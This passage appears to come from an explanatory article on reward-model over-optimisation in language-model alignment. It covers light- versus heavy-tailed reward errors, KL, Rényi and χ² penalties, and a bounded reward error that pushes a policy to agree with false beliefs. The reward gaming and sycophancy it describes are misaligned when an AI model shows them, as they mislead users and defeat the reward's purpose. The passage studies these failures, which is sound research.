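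If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the posterior's average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed. Their search for adversarial text found nothing close to the theoretical failure. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, and they doubt that errors are independent of value in practice. Dependence could explain why reward models with light tails still lead to over-optimisation.

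A stronger penalty than KL can help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. It proves that bounding this divergence limits the possible gain in reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but not the power law in the example above. The χ² penalty in χPO works similarly, and would be about 500 for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats.

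Neither penalty corrects a modest, systematic error. Although the extra reward of 0.5 for agreeing with a false belief is bounded, it raises agreement from 20% to 97% at β = 0.1. In their work on Wasserstein robustness, Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward without correcting the reward. They recommend correcting the reward first and then deciding how far the policy may move.
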